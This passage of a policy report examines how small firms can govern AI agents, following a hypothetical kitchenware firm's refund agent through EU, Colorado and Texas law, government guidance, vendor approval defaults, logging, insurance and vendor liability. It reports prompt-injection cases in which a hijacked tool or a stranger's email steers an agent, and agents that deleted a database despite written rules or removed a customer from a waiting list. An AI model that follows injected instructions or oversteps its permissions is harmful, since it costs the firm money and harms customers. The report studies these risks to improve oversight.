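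A bigger danger is that the owner could become a provider of high-risk AI without realising it. Suppose the vendor sells the refund agent for customer service, and she instructs it to sort job applications as well. She may have changed the system's intended purpose, in which case the Act would treat her firm as the provider. Under the Digital Omnibus, the original vendor must then supply documents, information about known weaknesses and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. An exclusion in the vendor's terms could therefore leave her 12-person firm with a developer's duties and the vendor with no obligation to help.

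Those duties are expensive. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) cites Commission estimates of hundreds of thousands of euros for a single high-risk product. ACT, a trade group, lobbied for relief for small technology companies, so it has an interest in stressing the cost. But even a tenth of that would be far too much for a shop hiring one packer, and the owner would do better to go back to reading the applications herself.

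### Relief for smaller firms

Most of the Act's relief for small firms is for those that build AI, so it doesn't help a shop that bought its agent ready-made. Small developers can submit simplified technical documents, run a simpler quality management system, and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under a regulator's supervision.

Lower fines do apply to deployers. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the usual maximum for breaking the transparency rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher of the two for a large company and the lower for a small one. If the kitchenware firm has a turnover of €1.5 million, it would face a fine of at most €45,000. The Act also requires national governments to consider a small firm's economic viability when they set penalties.

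Practical help has been slower to arrive. ACT asked for templates, tools and guidance as well as changes to the law, and says it mostly got changes to the law. The Digital Omnibus does require the Commission to publish practical examples of how to meet the literacy duty. A page of good examples would probably help most small deployers more than the postponement, since small firms tend to follow specific instructions better than general duties.

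### Colorado's legal defence

A law can give firms a reason to follow a voluntary framework without making it compulsory. Suppose a firm's hiring software unfairly rejects older applicants and the state sues. Without a special rule, the firm could present its risk management as evidence that it was careful, which the court might or might not accept. With an affirmative defence, the firm escapes liability if it proves that it met the conditions in the statute, even though the violation happened.

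Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered such a defence, and Dhiman notes that the Act recognised both the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for it. To use the defence, a firm also had to find and correct the violation itself. The law covered AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. It required deployers to take reasonable care, run a risk management programme and carry out annual impact assessments.

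Small firms had less reason than large ones to use the defence. The Act excused many deployers with fewer than 50 staff from the risk management programme and the impact assessments, the parts closest to the NIST framework. They still owed a duty of care, so the defence could have helped them. But if a small firm had a one in 1,000 chance each year of a case that would cost it $100,000, a perfect defence would be worth about $100 a year, enough to pay for an hour or two of somebody's time. It would be worth far more to a bank that makes thousands of lending decisions a week.

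Colorado never enforced the law, so nobody knows how firms would have responded to it. Its start date moved from February to 30 June 2026, and the attorney general then said he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI landscape*. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new law, told CBS News that the old one was "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

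According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. It covers automated tools that use personal data to "materially influence" a consequential decision. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) lists the main duties: firms must tell people about the tool, explain decisions that go against them, let them correct their data, and offer meaningful human review.

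ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the state dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments that firms had needed for protection against enforcement. A Colorado firm therefore has much less legal reason to follow NIST than it would have had under the old law. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the new law has no exemption for small deployers. However, the law also doesn't require them to have a risk management programme.

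A refund on a frying pan is very unlikely to count as a consequential decision. But if the kitchenware firm used AI to choose between applicants for a job in Denver, it would have to explain the result to those it turned down, which the owner could do without reading the AI RMF.

### Texas

Texas included a similar defence in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. A firm that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The Act covers firms of any size.

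However, its prohibitions for businesses are narrow. They mainly cover AI developed or deployed with intent to cause particular harms, such as encouraging self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. An agent that sends £400 to the wrong customer by mistake breaks none of these rules, so its owner would not need the defence. A legal defence makes a framework valuable only if the law also creates a liability that the firm might plausibly face.

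### The joint guidance on agents

The most detailed government guidance on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate, Australia's cyber security and intelligence agency, wrote it with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of the US agencies involved, announced it on 1 May. The guidance's stated audience is government, critical infrastructure and industry.

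The guidance is much more specific about agents than the NIST AI RMF. One of its examples closely resembles the kitchenware firm's case. An organisation uses an agent to sort customer support requests and connects another company's scheduling tool without checking what the tool can access. An attacker takes over the tool. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at the start, so the attacker can move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The example shows why organisations should limit each tool's access and check permissions again for every request.

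A shop owner has to rely on a vendor to build that check. The guidance has four chapters of recommendations. The first is mainly for developers and the second for developers and vendors. The other two are for vendors and the organisations that operate agents. Some of the advice in those two is simple enough for the kitchenware firm, such as giving the agent limited access at first and widening it as staff learn its weaknesses. But they also recommend that operators model threats using two specialist catalogues of attacks, and keep agents in separate "enclaves" that can't alter the logs. Nobody at the kitchenware firm would know how to start doing either, although the managed service provider might.

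The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That is sensible advice for a power station, but it is hard to interpret for the kitchenware firm, whose refund agent reads customers' addresses and spends the firm's money, usually in small amounts. A strict reading would rule out the product the owner has already bought. She is more likely to ignore the advice than to cancel her subscription, and she might then ignore the useful parts of the guidance too. A sentence on how to make a refund agent low-risk, for instance by capping each refund and the daily total, would help her more.

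### Shorter guidance for small firms

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a much shorter notice for readers including small and medium businesses. The notice followed a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The notice takes a couple of minutes to read and requires no technical knowledge. It recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they affect other people or outside services.

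In this case the agent was working for a customer, and the business was the one affected. The same could happen to the kitchenware firm if a customer's agent finds that its website accepts returns after the deadline. The notice tells organisations with online services to expect agents to find such weaknesses, which is useful advice for firms that have no agent of their own. It is less useful to firms that do, because its advice on limiting access is meant for individuals and it refers organisations to longer documents.

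In November 2024, the UK government began consulting on AI Management Essentials, a self-assessment questionnaire aimed mainly at smaller firms. The draft drew on the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, so an owner could use parts of all three without reading any of them. Its questions covered, for example, whether the firm kept a record of its AI systems and had an AI policy. Those questions are sensible, but they are about the organisation's processes, so the kitchenware firm could answer yes to both while its agent had no refund limit.

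Australia's National AI Centre published two versions of its *Guidance for AI Adoption* in October 2025, one for organisations that are starting out and a more detailed one for governance and technical specialists. Having separate versions means small operators don't have to sort out which guidance applies to them, as readers of NIST's generative AI profile do. But both versions cover AI in general, so a firm using an agent still has to work out what changes when the software can act by itself. NIST has a similar gap, and Dhiman describes proposals for an agent version of its AI RMF as coming from the wider community.

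### Two American bills

US Congressman Mike Collins introduced the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act in June 2025. According to the summary on congress.wiki, it would have NIST write easy-to-use guides for small firms, with examples from real companies, and distribute them through the Small Business Administration's local partners. Using the guides would be voluntary, and the plan would depend on funding.

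Under another bill from 2025, the AI for Main Street Act, small firms would get personal help with AI from Small Business Development Centers, a network of government-supported advice offices. An adviser could look at the kitchenware firm's settings, which no guide can do, but advisers can see only a limited number of firms each week. The two bills could work well together if the advisers used NIST's guides as their checklist.

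The Collins bill would also require NIST to report to Congress within four years on how firms had used the guides and what else they needed. But four years is a long time for this subject, and a guide to agents written in 2022 would have been nearly worthless by 2026. The feedback form under the Australian notice, where readers can say whether they will take action, is a quicker but weaker measure because it records intentions rather than use, and only from people willing to fill it in.

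### Should small firms be exempt?

The best argument for exempting small firms is that many compliance costs are fixed. If a risk management programme takes 60 hours to write, that is five hours of work per employee at a firm of 12 people and three minutes at a firm of 1,200. The EU accepted a version of this argument when it softened the AI literacy duty, citing evidence that the original duty burdened smaller firms in particular.

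The harm from a mistake depends on the task. An applicant who loses a job to a software error is harmed as much by a small employer as by a large one, and a two-person recruitment agency whose agent screens 10,000 applicants a year can treat far more people unfairly than a factory with 500 staff that hires 20. Headcount is also becoming a worse guide to how much a firm does, since a firm may have few staff because agents do most of its work.

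Any threshold also creates a problem for firms about to cross it. The Digital Omnibus extended some relief to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business definition but have fewer than 750 staff. This helps a company with 260 employees, but a company with 740 now faces the same problem. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports that the consumer group BEUC thought the wider package weakened key protections, while two industry groups called it a missed opportunity to simplify the rules further.

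The two arguments apply to different kinds of duty. Writing a risk programme takes about the same work however often a firm uses its AI, so the case for excusing small firms from it is strong. The work of explaining rejections grows with the number of people rejected, so there is much less reason for an exemption based on size. At ten minutes each, a firm that turns down 20 applicants a year spends a little over three hours on explanations, while the agency that turns down nearly 10,000 spends over 1,600. Colorado's new law roughly follows this division, since it drops the impact assessments for everyone and requires explanations from firms of every size.

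A third option is to put the duty on the vendor, as the EU did with the notice that a customer is dealing with AI. The vendor does the work once for all the firms it supplies, so a firm of 12 people gets the same notice as a firm of 12,000. This works for a notice, which can be nearly identical everywhere, but it would work less well for a refund limit, because the right amount differs from firm to firm.

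## Who controls a small firm's agent in practice

The vendor usually has more control over a small firm's agent than the owner does, because the vendor builds the settings and chooses the defaults. The owner mainly decides which accounts to connect and who checks the results. A managed service provider could take on much of the supervision, but there is little evidence of how often this happens. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from coverage, which does not help a firm supervise its agent.

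### Seven controls on the refund agent

An agent may involve both a model company, which trains the underlying AI model, and a software vendor, which turns that model into a product with connections and settings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The kitchenware firm's vendor therefore probably buys its model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the firm's owner may have no contract with that company.

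The table shows who can set each control on the refund agent. There seems to be no survey of who actually sets them, so the last column is a judgement based on vendors' documents and on how small firms handle other risks.

| Control | Model company | Software vendor | Managed service provider | Owner | Who normally does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may access | No | Decides what it can connect to | Yes, with an administrator's login | Yes | Whoever connects the accounts during setup |
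| Which actions need approval | Can train the model to ask first | Builds the options and picks the default | Yes, within those options | Yes, within those options | The vendor, through its default |
| How much it may pay out | No | Yes, if it builds a limit | Only if a limit exists | Only if a limit exists | Often nobody |
| Logs | Keeps some records of its own | Decides what to record and show | Can collect and read them | Can read what the vendor shows | The vendor keeps them, and often nobody reads them |
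| Stopping it | Can cut off the model | Builds the off switch | Yes, with the right login | Yes, and can also cut off its access to payments | The owner or the email lead |
| Reviewing its work | Can screen for dangerous actions | Can screen for dangerous actions | Can spot unusual totals | Yes | Staff, if anybody |
| Reporting an incident | Can report faults in the model | Can report faults in the product | Can pass a report on | Yes | The owner, if she notices |

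The owner has the most say over what the agent can access, but she may make all of those decisions in the few clicks it takes to connect it. Anthropic sells a package of agent workflows for small firms that connects to QuickBooks, PayPal and other common tools. In *Introducing Claude for Small Business*, Anthropic promises that existing permissions carry over, so an employee who can't see a file in QuickBooks can't see it through Claude either. That protects a firm whose staff have limited accounts. But if the owner of the kitchenware firm connects the agent with her own login, it can access whatever she can, which in a firm of 12 may be everything.

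### Guides for owners and guides for engineers

OpenAI publishes separate guides for people who build agents and people who use them. *A practical guide to building agents* is for product and engineering teams, which the kitchenware firm doesn't have. *A business leader's guide to working with agents* is for managers whose staff use ready-made agents. It recommends that employees look at the steps an agent took, check the output and ask for changes. It also recommends that managers decide what each agent is for, which data and tools it needs, and who maintains it.

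The owner could follow that advice in an afternoon. Other parts suit a bigger company, such as pairing new employees with senior reviewers or keeping a database of uses that the IT department might turn into projects.

OpenAI has already built some of the protections it describes into its product. It trained ChatGPT agent to seek confirmation before many real-world actions, to ask for oversight when sending emails, and to refuse high-risk actions such as financial transfers. An owner gets these protections without opening the guide, but she can't adjust them much. OpenAI writes that customers have limited ability to customise the guardrails of ready-made agents, "so choosing a well-designed option matters". Her most important decision may therefore be which product to buy. A cautious product can lose customers, because an owner who wants help with refunds will look for another agent if the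 first one refuses to move money.

Customers of Microsoft Copilot Studio and Google Gemini Enterprise design their own agents, setting triggers, actions and guardrails on a visual canvas, according to Staufer and colleagues. The agent can then start work whenever an email arrives, without human involvement. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer guardrails as optional modules, so whoever builds the agent has to know to add them.

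Vendors don't seem to publish how many customers read their guides. The nearest evidence comes from free half-day workshops that Anthropic held in ten US cities in 2026. Ochman (2026), in *What 1,000 small business owners taught us about AI*, reports that 80% of registrants ran companies with 5 to 50 employees. Their first questions were about privacy and security, including what Claude could see in QuickBooks and whether a malicious web page could hijack an agent. Many used Claude's chatbot every day but had never tried Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Some said they couldn't keep up with new features, and that any training they wrote for their staff was outdated almost immediately.

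Nearly two-thirds of attendees wanted hands-on help after the workshop. Ochman heads Anthropic's US small-business work and has products to promote, but this finding doesn't make the company's written guides look good. The attendees had spent half a day learning about AI, so the average owner probably knows less than they do.

### What a small firm gets by default

Suppose the kitchenware firm ran its refund agent in Claude Cowork. When Anthropic launched its small-business package in May 2026, it told owners that "you approve before anything sends, posts, or pays". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Scales Claude AI Across 7 Small Business Apps* reports that PayPal described its own connection to Claude in the same way. In the same announcement, Anthropic also said owners could let a task run from start to finish once they were ready.

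Since then, the default has moved towards fewer approvals. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes three modes. In Manual mode, the software pauses for a person's approval. In Auto mode, an automated check reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as unsafe. In Skip mode, nearly everything runs without either kind of review. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making Auto the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, the latter of which a firm of 12 would probably choose.

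Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* shows how the defaults differ for a larger customer.

| Setting in Claude Cowork | Team plan | Enterprise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can use Cowork | On | On |
| Tasks can run on Anthropic's servers | On | Off |
| Mode for new tasks | Auto, as the change rolls out | Manual, except in a Chrome side panel |
| Switching Cowork on or off | For the whole firm | For the whole firm or for particular groups |
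| Staff can permanently approve tools that change data | Off | Off |

The setting in the last row appears to protect the kitchenware firm while it is off. Staff must then approve a connected tool that can change data each time they start a task that uses it, and this presumably includes a refund tool. But in Auto mode, a tool marked "Needs approval" runs without asking unless the automated check flags the action. Anthropic's help pages don't make clear which rule takes precedence, so the owner would have to test it, for example by having the agent issue a £1 refund.

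When work involves money or messages sent in the user's name, Anthropic advises people to stay close and review what Claude does, or to consider going back to Manual. For a refund agent, that is more supervision than the company's default for small customers provides. The advice comes at the end of the help page, so an owner who accepts the default may not see it.

She could also set the refund tool to "Always ask", which is meant to work in every mode, though Anthropic is still introducing this option. With this setting, if the agent processes emails overnight, the task may wait until morning for an answer or finish without making the refund.

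None of these settings provides the £50 limit, because they apply to a tool rather than an amount, so a £5 refund and a £500 refund need the same approval. The owner could tell the agent in writing to ask about anything above £50, but PocketOS had written rules too, and its agent still deleted the database. Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* mentions "group spend limits" for larger customers, but those cap what staff spend on using Claude, not what Claude pays out. A dependable £50 limit would have to come from the software that sends the refund, such as the payment company's.

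### Approving nearly everything

Requiring approval achieves little if the person approves without looking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also ran an experiment, because the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness when most commands are harmless.

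A research vendor hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

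Anthropic's figures also show that human testers added little to Auto mode, the automated check. Auto mode alone would have blocked 937 dangerous commands, and adding a tester would have raised that to 943. Another 110 got past both.

The testers had less to lose than someone working on their own project. Anthropic also benefits from the result, because it sells the product and reports that Auto mode users produce about 25% more finished code changes. Still, a gap between 14% and 89% is too large to attribute entirely to testers who didn't care.

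A second comparison looks at real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the first because users choose their mode, and those who choose Manual may be doing riskier work.

This applies less well to refunds. A command that deletes a database looks dangerous to anyone who knows the language, but a £38 refund for a frying pan looks the same whether or not the customer sent the pan back. The email lead can find out by looking at the returns shelf, which an automated check may have no access to. So the experiment supports letting software screen for general dangers, but it gives little reason to stop people checking facts that only the firm has.

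How the software asks for approval probably matters too. Users rejected 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. People may look harder at one large decision than at 50 small ones, although plans also give them more to disagree with. The kitchenware firm could have its agent list the day's refunds for the email lead, who would check them against the returns at four o'clock and decide on them all at once.

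Many users also loosen their settings. In Anthropic's data, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

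Few Microsoft customers who got two-factor login by default turned it off, but it interrupted them far less often than these prompts do. Programmers are also better than most people at finding settings, so shop owners may change theirs less often.

### Logs and off switches

Staufer and colleagues report that the Breeze agents from HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, require approval for actions unless the person who sets them up decides otherwise. This default leaves a gap, because agents that start automatically, for example when a record changes, can run in the background without approval. An agent that answers incoming email would naturally start automatically.

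Breeze was also one of four agents in the index with no documented way to stop them while they ran on their own, along with agents from Alibaba, IBM and n8n. Staufer and colleagues used public information as of December 2025 and didn't test the products, so Breeze may have an undocumented stop button, or HubSpot may have added one since. But a stop button that isn't in the help pages would be of little use to the email lead at nine in the evening. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment.

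Twelve of the 30 provided no way to monitor use, or only a notice when the customer reached a usage limit. Claude Cowork offers more, but much of it is for firms with security staff. Anthropic lets Team and Enterprise customers send a record of tool use, file access and human approvals to their own monitoring software, which the kitchenware firm doesn't have. The email lead could scroll through past tasks, but the owner couldn't centrally manage the history of a session that another employee ran on their own computer.

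Syracuse University's IT office disabled Cowork for all users, mainly because the agent's activity didn't appear in audit logs or in the interface that large customers use to retrieve records (Syracuse University, *Claude Cowork*). By September 2026 that interface covered Cowork but the audit logs still didn't, according to *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), by the security vendor Harmonic Security. The university had somebody whose job was to find this gap and switch the product off, but at a firm of 12 the product stays on unless the owner happens to investigate.

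### What a service provider could do

The kitchenware firm's managed service provider may already have monitoring software. The provider could use it to collect the agent's records along with those of 50 other clients, and call the owner if refunds doubled in a week. The provider could also keep the agent in Manual mode and restrict which tools staff connect to it.

To change these settings in Cowork, the provider would need an owner's login to the firm's Claude account. That login would give an attacker who breaks into the provider's systems another way to reach the agent. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork Enterprise Admin Guide* explains that an administrator enables a connection for the whole organisation, and each user then links a personal account. So even with the owner's login, the provider could allow the PayPal connection but couldn't ensure that the bookkeeper links a limited PayPal account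 instead of the owner's.

Some settings are also easy to misunderstand. The firm's limits on network access apply to Cowork, but not to web search or many connected tools. A provider that blocks unknown websites, as it would on a laptop, may wrongly think it has restricted the agent's access to payments.

It is hard to say how many providers have the skill for this work, but they should at least hear about changes early. *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* (Mboizi, 2026) appeared in Channel Insider, a trade site for IT resellers and service providers, four days before the change took effect. But a provider whose contract covers laptops and email has little reason to act on the news, because nobody is paying it to look after the agent.

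Independent trainers may fill part of the gap, since they can give owners the hands-on help that so many asked for. Ochman reports that about one in five workshop attendees already taught other small businesses as a consultant or educator, and Anthropic has since started a programme to train more. But trainers who learned about agents from the vendor's course are less likely to tell owners that the vendor's default is wrong for their business.

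The firm's accountant may be a better check than any of them, at least on money. TechInformed's *Anthropic brings Claude workflows to small businesses* reports that Anthropic's workflow for closing the month's accounts still sends the result to the accountant for review. An accountant who has seen three years of the firm's books would notice refunds rising from 2% to 5% of sales, but only after the month ended, and would probably miss a single refund to the wrong person.

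### What insurers exclude

Liability insurance covers claims that a business harmed someone. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. This organisation is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001, though they share initials.

Insurers can choose whether to add the exclusions to a policy. Carrier Management (2026) describes three. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The second removes only that last category, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work. The exclusions define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses" (Big I, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative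 AI Exposures*), which clearly includes an agent that answers email.

Suppose the kitchenware firm were American and its general liability policy had the broadest exclusion. If its agent told a customer that a glass lid was safe under the grill, and the lid shattered and cut her hand, the insurer would probably refuse to pay. If the agent instead sent $400 to the wrong customer, the exclusion would make no difference, because general liability insurance doesn't cover a firm's loss of its own money.

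Nobody seems to know how many small firms have these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write them, told Carrier Management in July 2026 that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 exclusion records were in force by August, but the share of firms can't be calculated without knowing how many policies each record covers. A month later, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' wording still didn't mention AI. A policy that doesn't mention AI may well pay a claim, but the owner finds out only after making one.

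Owners may not find out about an exclusion any sooner. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) tells brokers that most of their clients haven't checked their cover, and *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that brokers are urging clients to check. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warning that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

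Errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in a firm's professional work, may pay for some wrong answers from chatbots, according to an expert quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. But the insurer Berkley has written a broad exclusion for this kind of insurance, which reportedly rules out claims over any use of AI, as well as claims about a firm's own AI policies and procedures. A firm with that exclusion could have no cover if someone sued over its AI policy, even if the policy was excellent.

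HSB, an insurer owned by Munich Re, has designed AI cover for small and medium-sized businesses to fill some of these gaps. In one of HSB's examples, an appliance retailer's employee uses a chatbot to write installation instructions for a dishwasher, which then leaks. When HSB announced the cover, regulators still had to approve it, and small firms could get it only through other insurers that added it to their policies. The cover includes injury, property damage and advertising claims, so it would help with the glass lid but not with the mistaken refund.

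An insurer that covers an agent's mistakes has a reason to ask who approves the agent's actions, while one that excludes AI doesn't need to ask. HSB's announcement doesn't mention any controls that a firm must have, although the policy itself might. It isn't clear how many insurers ask small firms about their agents. Fenwick thinks AI insurance is following the path of cyber insurance. Policies at first didn't mention cyber risk, then excluded it, and later insurers sold dedicated products to cover it. If Fenwick is right, insurers may eventually press small firms to adopt particular controls, as some now do with Cyber Essentials.

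### What large customers can ask for

A large customer could write rules about AI into a small supplier's contract. A hotel chain that buys pans from the kitchenware firm might insist that a person handle its orders. The firm could agree, but Cowork's approval settings work by tool, task and user, not by customer. The simplest way to comply would be to send the chain's emails to a separate inbox that the agent can't read.

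There is little evidence on how common such clauses are, and experience with Cyber Essentials suggests that contracts would prompt only a minority of firms to act. Some suppliers have a reason to act before a customer asks. Ochman describes HireEffect, a 20-person company in Dallas that handles payroll data for other businesses. Before letting staff use Claude, it created a register of every Claude workflow and a way to remove personal details. The register is close to the inventory of AI systems that NIST recommends, but Ochman doesn't mention NIST, and the company may have acted simply because its clients' data is sensitive.

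Large companies probably have more influence as the vendors' own customers. When Anthropic made Auto the default in Claude Code for smaller plans, it left the choice with Enterprise customers for the time being so their administrators could review the change. Buyers' demands may also explain what vendors publish, since purchasing departments know how to ask for a certificate. Staufer and colleagues found security or compliance standards documented for 25 of the 30 agents, but internal safety results for only five. A small firm benefits from this pressure only if the vendor improves the product for everyone, not just for Enterprise customers.

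### How much to leave to the vendor

Vendors can protect firms that never read a guide. They know far more than a shop owner about attacks on agents, and they can run tests and fix flaws that an owner can't. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test its agents against prompt injection, such as a stranger's email written to steer the agent. The testers tried 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in Auto mode. In separate tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, the automated check missed 7% of attacks after improvements, down from 12%.

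But those tests were on Claude Code, and a vendor can test only for failures it can foresee. Tony Severino, a painting contractor near Chicago, told Ochman that in an early bid Claude had estimated the size of the walls from the floor area instead of using the real measurements. No security check would block that error, but Severino caught it because he has run a painting firm since 1984.

Vendors also profit when customers use agents more. Ochman writes that owners who feel confident enough to connect their tools get far more value, and that adoption stalls when they have doubts. A vendor with that view has a reason to make connecting tools easy and approval requests rare. Its defaults can still be safe. Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code customers for the extra computing that the automated check uses, and a widely reported accident would hurt it more than a few extra prompts would.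 If its experiment's results are right, customers on smaller plans also got the safer setting first. But they had less time to review the change, and most have nobody to review it.

Business software contracts also commonly limit what a vendor owes when its product fails, often to what the customer has paid over some period. Suppose the kitchenware firm pays £50 a month and its contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees. If the agent pays out £9,000 in mistaken refunds over a bank holiday weekend, the firm can recover at most £600, even if the vendor admits the fault. The firm would bear most of the loss from a default the vendor chose. A cap can be reasonable, since a vendor that charges £50 a month can't insure every customer's entire turnover, but it weakens the vendor's financial reason to get a particular firm's settings right.

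Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a platform like HubSpot's as a joint product that neither the vendor nor the customer fully controls. The vendor can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect the model. If the customer left everything to the vendor, there would be some mistakes that nobody could notice.

### What only the owner can judge

The owner knows what a mistake costs and which of her staff has the time and confidence to overrule the agent. Wrongly refusing a refund might lose the firm £38, or it might lose a hotel customer that spends £6,000 a year. According to Ochman, a husband-and-wife branding agency in New Jersey automated its whole process from proposal to contract, but the couple still press "send" themselves on every email to a prospective client, a step that a vendor could not have known to leave to them.

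The owner must also decide when to relax a control. Ochman says owners responded well to the idea of treating Claude like a new employee and building trust over time. This is sensible if the trust is based on results. After three months, the bookkeeper could count how many of the agent's refunds were wrong, and the owner could then raise or lower the refund limit. Three months without a complaint is weaker evidence, because customers don't complain about refunds they shouldn't have received.

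Possibly no one monitors the whole process when an agent refunds a customer. The model company processes the agent's text, the vendor records which tools it used, and the payment company records the refund, but the pan is on a shelf in the kitchenware firm's stockroom. To find out whether the refund was right, someone has to check the payment record against the stockroom shelf, which only the firm's staff can see.

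Reporting is also weak. Anthropic asks Cowork users to report suspicious behaviour immediately, but an owner who finds one odd refund is more likely to correct it without reporting it. If 300 other firms have the same problem that week, none of them can tell that the product is at fault. The vendor could tell if they all reported it, but it has little commercial reason to warn firms that haven't noticed yet.

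The missing limit on payouts would be easier to add. A payment company could let each business cap the refunds that connected software may issue in a day, and enforce the cap on its own systems, where the agent can't change it. The owner would still have to choose the figure. If the firm normally refunds about £200 a day, a cap of £400 would leave room for days with more refunds than usual, and it would have limited the £9,000 paid out over the three-day weekend to £1,200.
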